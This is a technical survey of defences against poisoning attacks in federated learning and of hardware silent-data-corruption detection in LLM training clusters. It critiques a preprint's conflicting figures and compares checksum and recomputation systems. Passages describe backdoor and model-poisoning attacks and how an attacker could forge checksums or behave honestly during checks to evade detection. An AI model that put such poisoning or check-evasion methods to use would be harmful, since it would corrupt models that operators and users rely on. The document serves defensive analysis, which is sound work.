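Under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, no attack within the proposed limits reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of workers compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. A longer test ran for 5,000 rounds with model poisoners making up 0.1% of workers, ten times the proposed limit. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm bounding.

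The robust rules with proofs didn't always do better at higher shares of compromised workers either. With 10% compromised, attacks did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm bounding on FEMNIST, and about equal damage to both on CIFAR10. This happened even though the paper's definitions of Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean use the actual number of compromised workers, which a real server would have to guess.

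### Conflicting results for plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues claim that a large federated system doesn't need even these defences, because plain averaging is "highly robust" when the share of attackers is realistic. This is the paper's most surprising claim, since Blanchard and colleagues had proved that one worker can control an average.

The preprint gives two different sets of figures for FEMNIST.

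| Where in the paper | Accuracy without attack | Loss from data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Loss from model poisoning, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 83.4% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Results section | 82.3% | About 5 points | About 2 points |

The two versions differ on which attack is worse and on how large the losses are. The appendix gives a third figure for accuracy without attack, 82.4%, which is close enough to the second that rounding or a different run could explain the gap. Rounding cannot, however, explain the difference between a loss of 10 points and a loss of 2.

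There is a similar problem with Purchase. The results section describes the effect of model poisoning on Purchase and CIFAR10 as very low, but the introduction reports that accuracy on Purchase fell by 9 points, from 85.4% to 76.4%. The introduction gives a smaller fall for CIFAR10, from 86.6% to 82.9%.

The claim depends a good deal on which figures are right. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks deserve attention because a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% is significant for a real service. By that standard, losing 9 or 10 points to a ten-thousandth of the workers is a serious failure.

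### How often the server picks an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the robustness of averaging by the way the server samples workers. It picks so few of them that many rounds include no attacker at all. If a share m of all workers is compromised and the server picks s of them at random, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

1 − (1 − m)ˢ

With m at 0.01% and s at 50, this is about 0.5%, so 199 rounds in 200 are clean. But training takes many rounds, and over T of them the chance of at least one attacker is

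1 − (1 − m)ˢᵀ

Over 1,000 rounds, this chance is about 99%. The table shows the chances for the paper's own settings, for this longer run, and for rounds with 5,000 workers, the upper end in production according to the paper.

| Setting, with 0.01% of workers compromised | Workers per round | Rounds | Chance of an attacker in a given round | Chance of an attacker at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
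| FEMNIST | 50 | 500 | 0.5% | 92% |
| CIFAR10 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 92% |
| Purchase | 25 | 500 | 0.25% | 71% |
| Longer run | 50 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99% |
| Very large rounds | 5,000 | 1,000 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues write that, under plain averaging, the attack prevents any further learning once the server picks a single model poisoner. Most of their runs with averaging should therefore have ended with a ruined model, yet they report accuracies of 73% and above.

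The way accuracy was measured probably explains this. Each run's score is the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. On FEMNIST, the server picks its first attacker after about 200 rounds on average. By then the model may have learned most of what it will ever learn, and a later drop in accuracy doesn't lower the score. The results for averaging therefore show how good the model became before the first attack, not that training converges despite one.

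This could also explain the conflicting figures, though that is only a guess. In about one run in ten, an attacker would appear within the first 20 rounds, before the model had learned much, and that run would score badly.

If an operator saved the model after every round and returned to the best version after an attack, the highest accuracy would be a fair measure. But restoring a saved model is itself a defence. It requires a trustworthy way to test each model, and the operator would have to repeat it whenever another attacker appeared.

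Saving models would help much less with 5,000 workers per round, because the server would complete only one or two rounds, on average, before the first attacker appeared. That is hardly enough to train anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues noticed that, with 1% of workers compromised, larger rounds made model poisoning worse under averaging. This finding undermines the idea that sampling protects production systems with much larger rounds than theirs.

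In the smaller simulations, 0.01% of workers is a tenth of a worker (out of 1,000) or half a worker (out of 5,000). The paper reports accuracies for model poisoning at 0.01% on both CIFAR10 and Purchase but does not explain how it simulated a fraction of an attacker.

### Why norm bounding does most of the work

The results for norm bounding are easier to trust, because there is a simple reason to expect them. If the maximum length is M, an attacker in a round of s workers can contribute at most M/s to the step. Over T rounds, the server picks about m × s × T attackers, so all their contributions together come to at most about

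m × s × T × M/s = m × T × M

The number of workers per round cancels out because larger rounds include more attackers but give each one less influence. This agrees with another of the paper's findings, that round size made no noticeable difference to attacks on the robust rules.

On FEMNIST, with 0.01% of workers compromised, all the attackers together can add a total of 0.05M over 500 rounds of training, which is one-twentieth of the length of a single full-sized update. In the longer test, with 0.1% of workers compromised and 5,000 rounds, the total is 5M, a hundred times as much. Norm bounding began to lose accuracy in that test. With 10% of workers compromised, the total reaches 50M in 500 rounds.

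This calculation leaves out how honest workers react. They compute their next updates from the model that the attackers have pushed, and will often pull it back, though a push in an unlucky direction could have lasting effects. The calculation still shows why the defence matters more than the sampling. Without a limit on the length of updates, one attacker can do unlimited damage however rarely the server picks it. A limit makes the damage depend on the attackers' share, and attackers with a share of 0.01% can do very little.

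Scoring by the highest accuracy could hide some late damage here too. The 5,000-round test is somewhat reassuring because Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout training, and it was still rising under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

Norm bounding also takes much less computation than most rules with proven guarantees. It computes one length for each update, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 updates, that means about 12.5 million comparisons per round, each between vectors with one entry per model parameter. Based on the experiments, an operator has little reason to do this extra computation to defend against untargeted attacks by 1% of workers or fewer.

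### Proofs for smaller shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues ended by asking for guarantees that apply when the server samples only a small fraction of workers in each round. Several of the researchers behind the worst-case theory took up this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024). They worked out how many attackers the server should prepare for in each sample.

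The difficulty is that a random sample can contain more than its fair share of attackers. If the server prepares for f attackers among s sampled workers, one round with more than f can break the guarantee. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least p, no round out of T exceeds f if

s × D ≥ ln(T / (1 − p))

Here D measures how far the share that the server prepares for, a = f/s, lies above the true share m:

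D = a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m))

The formula applies when a is larger than m and smaller than one half. With m = 0.01%, 50 workers per round, 1,000 rounds and a required probability of 99%, the right side of the condition is about 11.5. The left side is 10.0 when preparing for two attackers, which is slightly too low, and 16.3 when preparing for three. So a robust rule that can handle 3 attackers in 50 has a guarantee for the entire run.

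In the theorem, the part of the error bound due to attackers grows in proportion to f/s. Preparing for 3 attackers in 50 instead of 10 therefore reduces that part by more than two-thirds. An operator who accepts the argument about costs can keep a worst-case guarantee and choose a smaller f.

The same theory shows that sampling can make things worse. If 25% of all workers were Byzantine and the server picked 50 at a time, the average round would include 12 or 13 of them. But over 1,000 rounds, there is about a 12% chance that at least one would include 25 or more, and no rule that relies on the updates alone can handle that. Larger samples reduce this danger for a robust rule, but under plain averaging they give attackers more opportunities.

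### Backdoors and more recent tests

Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors aside because an untargeted attack affects every user and may go unnoticed for a long time. They mention in an appendix that flipping labels can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences, although label flipping hardly reduced overall accuracy in their own tests. Because a backdoor affects only a few inputs, an attacker may need only a small influence on the model to plant one.

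*Hammer and Anvil* found that norm bounding can fail in this way. One malicious worker in 20, sending updates of the maximum permitted length, planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time in a CIFAR10 model. A limit low enough to stop the attack would have made the model much less accurate on ordinary images. However, that share of malicious workers, 5%, is 500 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

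Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors under more realistic conditions in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 workers with uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections, and the server picked 10 at random in each round. They scored attacks on the last tenth of the rounds so that a single good or bad round would not decide the result.

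Attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became much less reliable. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one backdoor attack still worked consistently, while three others did poorly. On another tabular dataset, an attack succeeded at one particular share of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, and an operator would probably notice the collapse. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

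These results support the complaint that standard tests exaggerate the danger, but the experiments didn't test the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues made between 1% and 10% of the workers malicious. At 10%, about two rounds in three include at least one attacker, compared with one in 200 in the FEMNIST experiment. They used plain averaging with no defence, and left out their results for untargeted attacks because these were incomplete.

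The same paper lists 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. Only three offered Krum or a similar rule, and the list shows no protection against poisoning for the other eleven. Many developers seem to have decided that Byzantine-robust rules aren't worth the trouble, but if so, many of them have also gone without norm bounding, which takes little computation and has much better evidence behind it than plain averaging.

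The most direct challenge to the argument about costs comes from Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*. They agree that running a coordinated botnet would be expensive, but argue that malware could poison updates without any coordination. In their attack, each infected phone computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction according to preset instructions. The phone calculates the size of the shift from the shared models it has received. They report that the attack got past eight defences.

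This answers only part of the argument. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed their attackers to collude freely, and most of the expense they described comes from obtaining phones and keeping control of them undetected, which someone spreading malware must still do. Mouri and colleagues also accept earlier estimates that a successful attack usually needs about 20% of workers, which is 2,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning.

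Researchers haven't settled on a realistic share of malicious clients either. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the literature treats 0.01% to 10% as practical, a thousandfold range. The evidence for norm bounding at shares of 0.1% or less still comes mainly from the 2021 experiments and from the arithmetic that makes their results plausible.

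The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% also apply only to attackers, since they depend on what it costs to compromise a phone. An accident, such as a faulty app release, could affect far more than 0.1% of phones in a day.

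## The case for detecting and repairing hardware faults

Engineers who run large data centres tend to treat a wrong update as a sign of a broken machine. Since they hold all the data and can repeat any doubtful calculation, they prefer to find the machine, replace it and discard its recent work. A robust aggregation rule would instead leave the machine running and limit its influence in every round.

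Their argument depends on a difference between accidents and attacks. A defective chip makes the same sorts of errors whichever checks the operator runs, so a check only has to catch errors that occur by chance. Much of the recent evidence comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance trains large language models (LLMs) on clusters of around 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs).

### Checking memory and arithmetic

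Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect memory by storing a few extra bits beside each block of data. Each extra bit records whether a particular subset of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the hardware can tell which one from the records that no longer match, and flips it back. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the usual codes correct one wrong bit and detect two, but can miss three or more. The codes also don't detect arithmetic errors, so if a chip calculates that 2 + 2 = 5, the memory will store the 5 as valid data.

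For arithmetic, the classic check is a checksum. Most of the work in training a language model consists of multiplying matrices, such as these (a semicolon starts a new row):

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The computer can get the same two numbers with less work by adding up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that column: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. A similar shortcut gives the column sums, 62 and 72. If a flipped bit turns the 50 in AB into 54, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72. The entry in row 2, column 2 must therefore be 4 too large, so the computer can correct it.

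For large matrices this takes little extra work. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while the shorter route takes a million, plus some additions.

Rounding makes the check harder to use in practice. LLM training mostly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The two calculations round differently, so their results disagree slightly even on a healthy chip, and these discrepancies can hide a small hardware error. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how AEGIS, a system they built at ByteDance, works around this. A GPU's matrix units add up products in a 32-bit format and round only at the end, so AEGIS takes its sums before the rounding. In their tests, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded results to detect them as reliably. When a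 checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation while the GPU is idle and reports a fault only if the repeat gives a different result.

### Doing the same work twice

Checksums work well for matrix products, but Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a similar shortcut is hard or impossible to find for non-linear operations. Repeating the calculation works for any operation. The computer can reduce each result to a short fingerprint that changes if any single bit changes, then compare the two fingerprints. Many training systems already repeat some calculations, because they save memory by deleting intermediate results and recomputing them later in the same step. AEGIS checks for faults by comparing the original results with the recomputed ones.

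*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) extends this to every operation. It reuses existing recomputation where possible and runs the other duplicates while GPUs would otherwise be waiting. In tests on up to 32 GPUs, running every operation twice slowed training by only 3–14%.

ByteDance ran AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs. Only three had caused a visible failure in training. Repeated calculations exposed 12, while checksums and related warnings exposed the other six. One of the faults was a single flipped bit in memory, which ECC should have corrected. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check. Lei and colleagues accept that there may have been others.

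Repeating a computation on the same chip won't reveal a fault that causes the same error every time, so the operator also needs to compare different machines. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SDCHunter, another ByteDance system, which does this when training behaves oddly. It divides the machines into two halves that can each run the same training, gives both the same data, and compares fingerprints of the results that GPUs pass to one another. If the fingerprints differ, a third group of healthy machines can show which half is wrong. The operator removes the suspect group and training resumes within an hour, while a slower comparison on the removed machines finds the faulty GPU.

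This works only if healthy machines produce identical results down to the last bit, which they normally don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. ByteDance fixes the order of every such operation, and Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01% from doing so.

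SDCHunter reportedly detected all the confirmed faulty GPUs in the available records. That figure excludes unconfirmed faults, so its 91% detection rate for deliberately inserted errors is more informative.

### Going back to a clean model

Watching the loss and the size of the gradient takes almost no computation, but it misses most faults. When Zheng and colleagues inserted errors as a test, the loss revealed 16% of the errors and the gradient 17%, after average delays of 127 and 109 steps. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can stay close to normal while errors make the model's parameters drift from their correct values.

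Delays in detecting a fault matter because operators recover by going back to their latest checkpoint, a periodically saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. If a fault has gone unnoticed for a hundred steps, that checkpoint may already contain the damage. Even if it doesn't, operators lose all the work done since it was saved.

Altenbernd and colleagues try to catch the damage sooner. They track how much each step changes the parameters, and if that amount jumps, they recompute the step. In experiments on a single GPU, inserted faults raised the final loss of a model with 60 million parameters from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. Without recomputation, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

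Recomputing a step repairs the model but leaves the faulty GPU in the cluster. Every fault that AEGIS detected recurred on the same device. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Removing such devices should make later faults rarer. ByteDance's incidents did fall from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, but these numbers are too small to prove much. To find the faulty machine, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes repeating the work on each row and each column of machines. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross.

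### TrainSDC: protecting each part of the model differently

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, looked for the errors that do lasting harm, so that operators could address only those. They trained two small language models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, and inserted errors into one type of calculation at a time. In 1% of training steps, they chose 100,000 numbers on one GPU and flipped four random bits in each. They measured how far the loss rose above that of a run without inserted errors, both when the gap was largest and at the end of training.

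Both models are Transformers, the design behind most large language models. For each word, a Transformer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with other words' keys to calculate a weight for each of those words, then mixes their values in those proportions.

Errors in the attention values, and in the layers that process each word separately, caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys hardly affected the loss at first but left some of the worst damage at the end of training. The attention weights always add up to one, so a wrong query can't make the output enormous, but it makes the model draw on the wrong words and learn from the result. An operator watching for jumps in the loss would therefore miss much of the lasting damage.

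These errors were all in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, errors did similar harm almost wherever they occurred.

TrainSDC therefore combines three protections. It computes queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the numbers grow or shrink across selected layers and compares each worker with the median of the others. Robust aggregation uses the same median to compute the update, but TrainSDC uses it only to help find a broken machine. If either check raises an alarm, the workers discard that step's gradients and recompute them.

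TrainSDC makes bit flips in the backward pass less harmful by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵ and then dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, has the exponent bits 01101011 in bfloat16. If the fourth bit flips from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes 65,536 times too large. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻⁵ and its exponent bits are 01111010. The same flip now turns a 1 into a 0 and makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, so the update loses only one tiny contribution. Scaling doesn't help with the first bit, which is 0 for any number below 2, but flipping that bit makes the number so large that a simple check can find it.

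Xia and colleagues tested the whole system on two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, trained from random starting values on six GPUs. They inserted 813 faults over 814 steps, a far higher rate than any real cluster should see. Each "sparse" fault corrupted 10 numbers, and each "dense" fault corrupted 100,000. The table shows the resulting rise in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better). The slowdown is the extra time per step when there are no faults. In each cell, the figure for Llama comes first.

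| Protection | Slowdown | Perplexity rise, sparse faults | Perplexity rise, dense faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.04 / 5.43 | Training diverged |
| Watching for loss spikes | About 0 | 4.03 / 5.24 | 27.6 / 36.3 |
| ATTNChecker (checksums for attention) | 7.65% / 36.7% | 4.07 / 5.06 | 25.4 / 37.1 |
| LLMFT (a trained fault detector) | 13.5% / 5.62% | 3.86 / 5.33 | 22.2 / 29.5 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' method | 12.1% / 11.2% | 2.49 / 3.24 | 1.25 / 1.14 |
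| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | About 0 / about 0 | 0.173 / 0.175 |

Altenbernd and colleagues' method did better against dense faults than sparse ones, probably because smaller errors often failed to trigger its alarm. TrainSDC handled sparse faults even though its forward checks missed more than half of them, mainly because it scales the gradients. Scaling alone kept the rise in perplexity to 0.07 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. Against dense faults, scaling alone ended in infinite values, and only the full combination worked. False alarms were rare, at one in 1,628 clean steps.

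These results come from short runs of small models. When TrainSDC repeated a step, the researchers switched the faults off, and Altenbernd and colleagues did the same. In a real cluster, a defective GPU might err again during the repeat. ByteDance's faulty GPUs usually erred only some of the time, so a repeat would often succeed, but TrainSDC doesn't test what happens when a repeat fails.

### Comparing the costs

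Altenbernd and colleagues reported that their method slowed training by about 1%, but Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 11–12%. One likely reason is that the method examines every parameter once per step, however much data the step uses. Altenbernd and colleagues used 512 text sequences per step and Xia and colleagues only 48, so the examination took up a larger share of a shorter step. Xia and colleagues also had to adapt LLMFT's detector to their models without retraining it, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

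AEGIS slowed ByteDance's production training by 0.86% while running checksums on only a sample of calculations. With all its checks on, it slowed training by at most 2.6% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. SDCHunter's comparisons add less than 4%, and only during an investigation. These figures cover different amounts of protection, so they can't be used to rank the two systems, but they suggest that a large operator can check most of its arithmetic using a few per cent of its computing time.

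Keeping a training run going through crashes can take far more computation. *SPARe*, a design for clusters of over 100,000 GPUs, lets training continue when machines stop working, but requires two to three times the computation.

### Clusters that never see a single update

Robust aggregation needs access to each worker's separate update, which large clusters usually don't provide. Their workers add up the gradients among themselves, using an operation called all-reduce. Suppose four workers hold 1, 1, 1 and −23. The first sends 1 to the second, which adds its own 1 and sends 2 to the third. The third sends 3 to the fourth, which adds −23 to get −20, and that total then goes back to everyone. Real systems split the updates into pieces that travel at the same time, and some networks do the adding in their switches, but the workers still receive only the total. They can't compute the median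 of the individual updates from −20, which could equally have come from four workers that each held −5.

This arrangement is meant to limit network traffic. With all-reduce, each worker sends about twice the size of one update, however many workers take part. If 1,000 workers each had to collect everyone's update to run Krum, each would receive 999 updates per step. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, that is about 140 terabytes per worker per step.

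The median and trimmed mean could avoid most of this traffic because they handle each parameter separately. Each worker could collect one slice of the parameters from all the others, compute the median of that slice and send out the result. However, the operator could no longer add gradients inside the network, and a defective worker could corrupt its slice for everyone.

The problem is worse when a model is split across GPUs. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so some GPUs hold the early layers and others the later ones, or several GPUs each hold part of a single layer's matrices. These GPUs update different parameters, so comparing their updates would be meaningless. If 1,024 GPUs hold 16 copies of a model, each spread over 64 GPUs, a robust rule has only 16 updates to compare, and one faulty GPU can spoil the work of the other 63 in its group.

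Summing also lets one bad gradient spoil a whole step. Many training programs shrink the combined gradient if it is longer than a set limit. Altenbernd and colleagues note that if one worker's error makes that length infinite, the program multiplies everything by zero and discards the work of every GPU. Most of the checks described above avoid this because they run inside the workers, before the gradients are combined. Errors can still occur during the summing, leaving workers with slightly different models. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* brings the copies back into agreement at intervals.

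### When someone wants to pass the check

Supporters of worst-case guarantees can reply that an attacker could evade these checks. In the earlier example, the correct product was [19 22; 43 50]. An attacker could report [20 21; 42 51] instead. Every entry is wrong, but the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72. A faulty chip is extremely unlikely to produce errors that cancel like this, but an attacker only needs to know which sums the operator checks.

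An attacker who controls a worker can also skip such arithmetic and report that the check succeeded. Comparing machines is more secure, but an attacker who recognises a repeated batch could behave honestly until the investigation ends. Zheng and colleagues rely on faults being rare and independent. Colluding attackers could make every group produce the same error, which Zheng and colleagues say comparison can't resolve.

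Some accidents pass these checks too. A false label or a software bug that behaves consistently produces the same wrong gradient on every machine. AEGIS caught one bug, but only because the bug overwrote memory and made two runs of the same calculation differ.

This reply matters most where the operator doesn't control the machines. Inside one company's data centre, an attacker would first have to break in, and might then find easier ways to damage the model.

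### Redundant work with and without an adversary

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents one scheme for clever attackers and another for weaker failures, so it gives an idea of what an operator saves by ruling out the attackers. Both schemes give the same task to several workers and compare the answers.

Aspis is the scheme for handling attackers. With seven workers, the server divides each batch of data into 35 pieces and has each possible group of three workers process one piece. Any two workers share five pieces, and their results on those pieces should match exactly. If at most two workers are Byzantine, an honest worker can disagree with at most two others, so the server can safely flag anyone who disagrees with three or more.

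Two colluding attackers can still do some damage, because they can outvote the one honest worker on each of the five pieces they share. But if they lied about all five, they would disagree with five honest workers, and the server would flag them. They can lie about only two pieces without being flagged, which corrupts 2 of the 35, or about 6%.

Now suppose the two workers are merely broken. Their errors won't match, so they can't outvote anyone. A worker that gets everything wrong disagrees with all six others, and the server flags it immediately. If a worker gets only one piece wrong, the other two workers on that piece outvote it.

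Aspis needs many pieces, so each batch must be large, and large batches often make training less effective. The scheme for weaker failures, Aspis+, needs only seven pieces for seven workers, arranged so that any two workers share exactly one. With 15 workers, Aspis needs 455 pieces and Aspis+ needs 35. The server changes the arrangement in every round, and in experiments it identified all the faulty workers within about five rounds. That result assumes that the faulty workers are a random selection, collude little and stay the same for a few rounds at a time. Some of them attacked deliberately, though, using the method from *A Little Is Enough*.

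The difference is larger if the operator wants exactly the result that honest workers would have produced. Konstantinidis and colleagues cite a proof that with q Byzantine workers, this takes at least 2q + 1 copies of each calculation, so ten attackers would require 21. When errors are accidental, two copies reveal an error and a third shows which copy was wrong, unless two machines make the same mistake. Park and colleagues can therefore protect a whole training run by doing everything only twice. Aspis and Aspis+ do everything three times and need a reliable server that receives each worker's gradients separately. A cluster that sums gradients in the network doesn't have such a server.

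## Do hardware faults behave like attackers?

Designers of worst-case guarantees treat a broken chip as a Byzantine worker. Operators who repair their machines assume that chips fail rarely and one at a time, and that the resulting errors are untargeted. Researchers can now check both assumptions, because operators have published failure counts and some have made defective GPUs available for experiments. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers imitate defects on healthy hardware or in a computer model of a chip. Simulations can cover thousands of faults, but their results apply to real clusters only if real chips fail in the same ways.

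### How often it happens

Google, Meta and Alibaba first reported silent data corruption in CPUs rather than GPUs. Meta found it in about 1 in 1,000 machines, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* cites two later figures from the training of large models. In its first report on Gemini, from December 2023, Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two. In its July 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues note that this was only about 1.4% of all the interruptions caused by hardware.

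There are two newer counts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists 37 interruptions (5.5% of the total) from silent data corruption or other numerical problems on about 32,000 GPUs. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents at ByteDance. Dividing the counts by the amount of computing makes them easier to compare.

| Training | GPU-hours | Events | Events per million GPU-hours |
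|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 21 million | 6 interruptions | 0.3 |
| Run on 32,000 GPUs | About 56 million | 37 interruptions | 0.7 |
| ByteDance | 35 million | 18 incidents | 0.5 |

The GPU-hours for the 32,000-GPU run are estimated from its rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines per day, assuming eight GPUs per machine. At ByteDance's rate, a 10,000-GPU cluster would have an incident about every eight days, and a 100,000-GPU cluster would have more than one a day.

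The three rates measure different things, although they look similar. The first two count only problems that stopped training, and some of the 37 interruptions may not have been caused by faulty hardware. ByteDance looked for wrong results directly, and only three of its 18 incidents had caused a visible failure. If the same proportion applied to Llama 3, Meta would have had about 30 unnoticed incidents in addition to its six interruptions.

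The counts also depend on how thoroughly an operator tests for faults. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Meta now screens machines by repeating calculations, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that this catches over twice as much corruption as the chip vendor's tool.

Testing machines before they enter service isn't enough, because many defects develop with use. At ByteDance, a quarter of the confirmed cases appeared before deployment and another quarter in the first two months. A further 10% appeared within six months, and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time.

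### What one wrong bit does to an average

Suppose 1,000 workers train a model with 10,000 parameters, and every entry of every honest update is 0.01. A computer stores a 32-bit floating-point number as a sign, an eight-bit exponent and a 23-bit fraction. Since 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, and the format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, the stored exponent is 120, or 01111000 in binary. The table shows what happens to one entry if a single bit flips.

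| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| First exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| One of the next four exponent bits | Between 0.00004 and 5 × 10⁻²² |
| One of the last three exponent bits | 0.16, 0.04 or 0.02 |
| First fraction bit | 0.0139 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.01, changed by about one part in ten million |

Flipping the first exponent bit raises the average for that entry to 3.4 × 10³³. The other flips are almost harmless once the server divides by 1,000. Even a flip that changes the value to 0.16 raises the average only from 0.01 to 0.01015.

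Norm bounding limits the damage from the one dangerous flip. An honest update here has length 1, because 10,000 entries of 0.01 give a squared length of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If the server shrinks longer updates to length 1, the corrupt entry becomes about 1 and the worker's other entries become nearly 0. The average is then 0.01099 for the corrupt entry and 0.00999 for the rest, so the step is 10% too long in one of 10,000 directions.

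The calculation may go slightly differently in practice. Squaring 3.4 × 10³⁶ gives a number too large for the 32-bit format, so a simple program would record the update's length as infinite and multiply the whole update by zero. The server would lose only one worker's contribution for that round.

A flip in the last fraction bit needs no defence, because ordinary rounding causes errors of about the same size. But this example assumes that a fault changes one bit of a finished update. Real defects act during the calculation, so a wrong number can spread through many later steps before the worker sends its update.

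### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports the most direct test. A cloud provider supplied 15 machines that had failed its checks because of silent data corruption. Ma, Pei and colleagues paired each one with a healthy machine, ran identical training on both, and fixed the order of every calculation so that any difference had to come from the hardware.

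In one experiment, researchers corrected each defective machine's output after every block of the model so that errors couldn't build up. Three of the machines made no errors under these conditions. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the results from one type of calculation were wrong. Some errors were trillions of times larger than the correct value, but a ratio like that can come from a small error in a number that should have been almost zero.

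In another experiment, they let errors build up over a single training step and compared the gradients. The worst error on any machine was 5.1% of the true gradient's length, and the figure for the median machine was 0.8%. In the earlier example with four workers, the 5.1% error would be like the faulty worker sending 0.95 instead of 1.

Ma and colleagues then trained models without correcting the errors. When they trained from scratch, the loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the parameters moved further and further from the healthy model's. This drift may not count as damage in any useful sense. The parameters drifted at similar speeds on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors mainly set training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss then widened the gap between the two models.

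Their tests on an existing language model support this. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further for particular tasks) on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from healthy machines. These models gave some different answers, but no more than when the researchers only changed the order of the training data.

On one task, however, three machines had sudden jumps in the loss. Two recovered, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. The same machine produced normal models for other tasks. A visible error can therefore be temporary or ruin the model, depending on when it happens.

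In these experiments, the defective machine did all the computing. In a cluster of 1,000 workers, averaging would reduce one machine's 5.1% error to about 0.005% of the gradient. However, the training runs were short, and close monitoring seems to have made errors less frequent. One machine made errors at every step when the researchers compared only its gradients, but very few when they stopped to check every block. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two defective GPUs.

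Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs in ByteDance's clusters, measuring how often each gave a wrong result when it repeated the work that had first raised suspicion. Some erred every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. Many erred only in certain operations or for certain input ranges, and the size of the errors ranged from less than 0.001 to very large. Meta (2025) adds that faults can also depend on voltage, clock frequency and temperature.

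In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in at least six of them, often at different steps, and some of the others ran normally. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time. In other cases, a wrong number crashed the program. One GPU miscounted the pieces of data it had to distribute, and the program stopped later, at a correct line of code. Such failures are visible, but they look like software bugs, so engineers can spend weeks searching the code.

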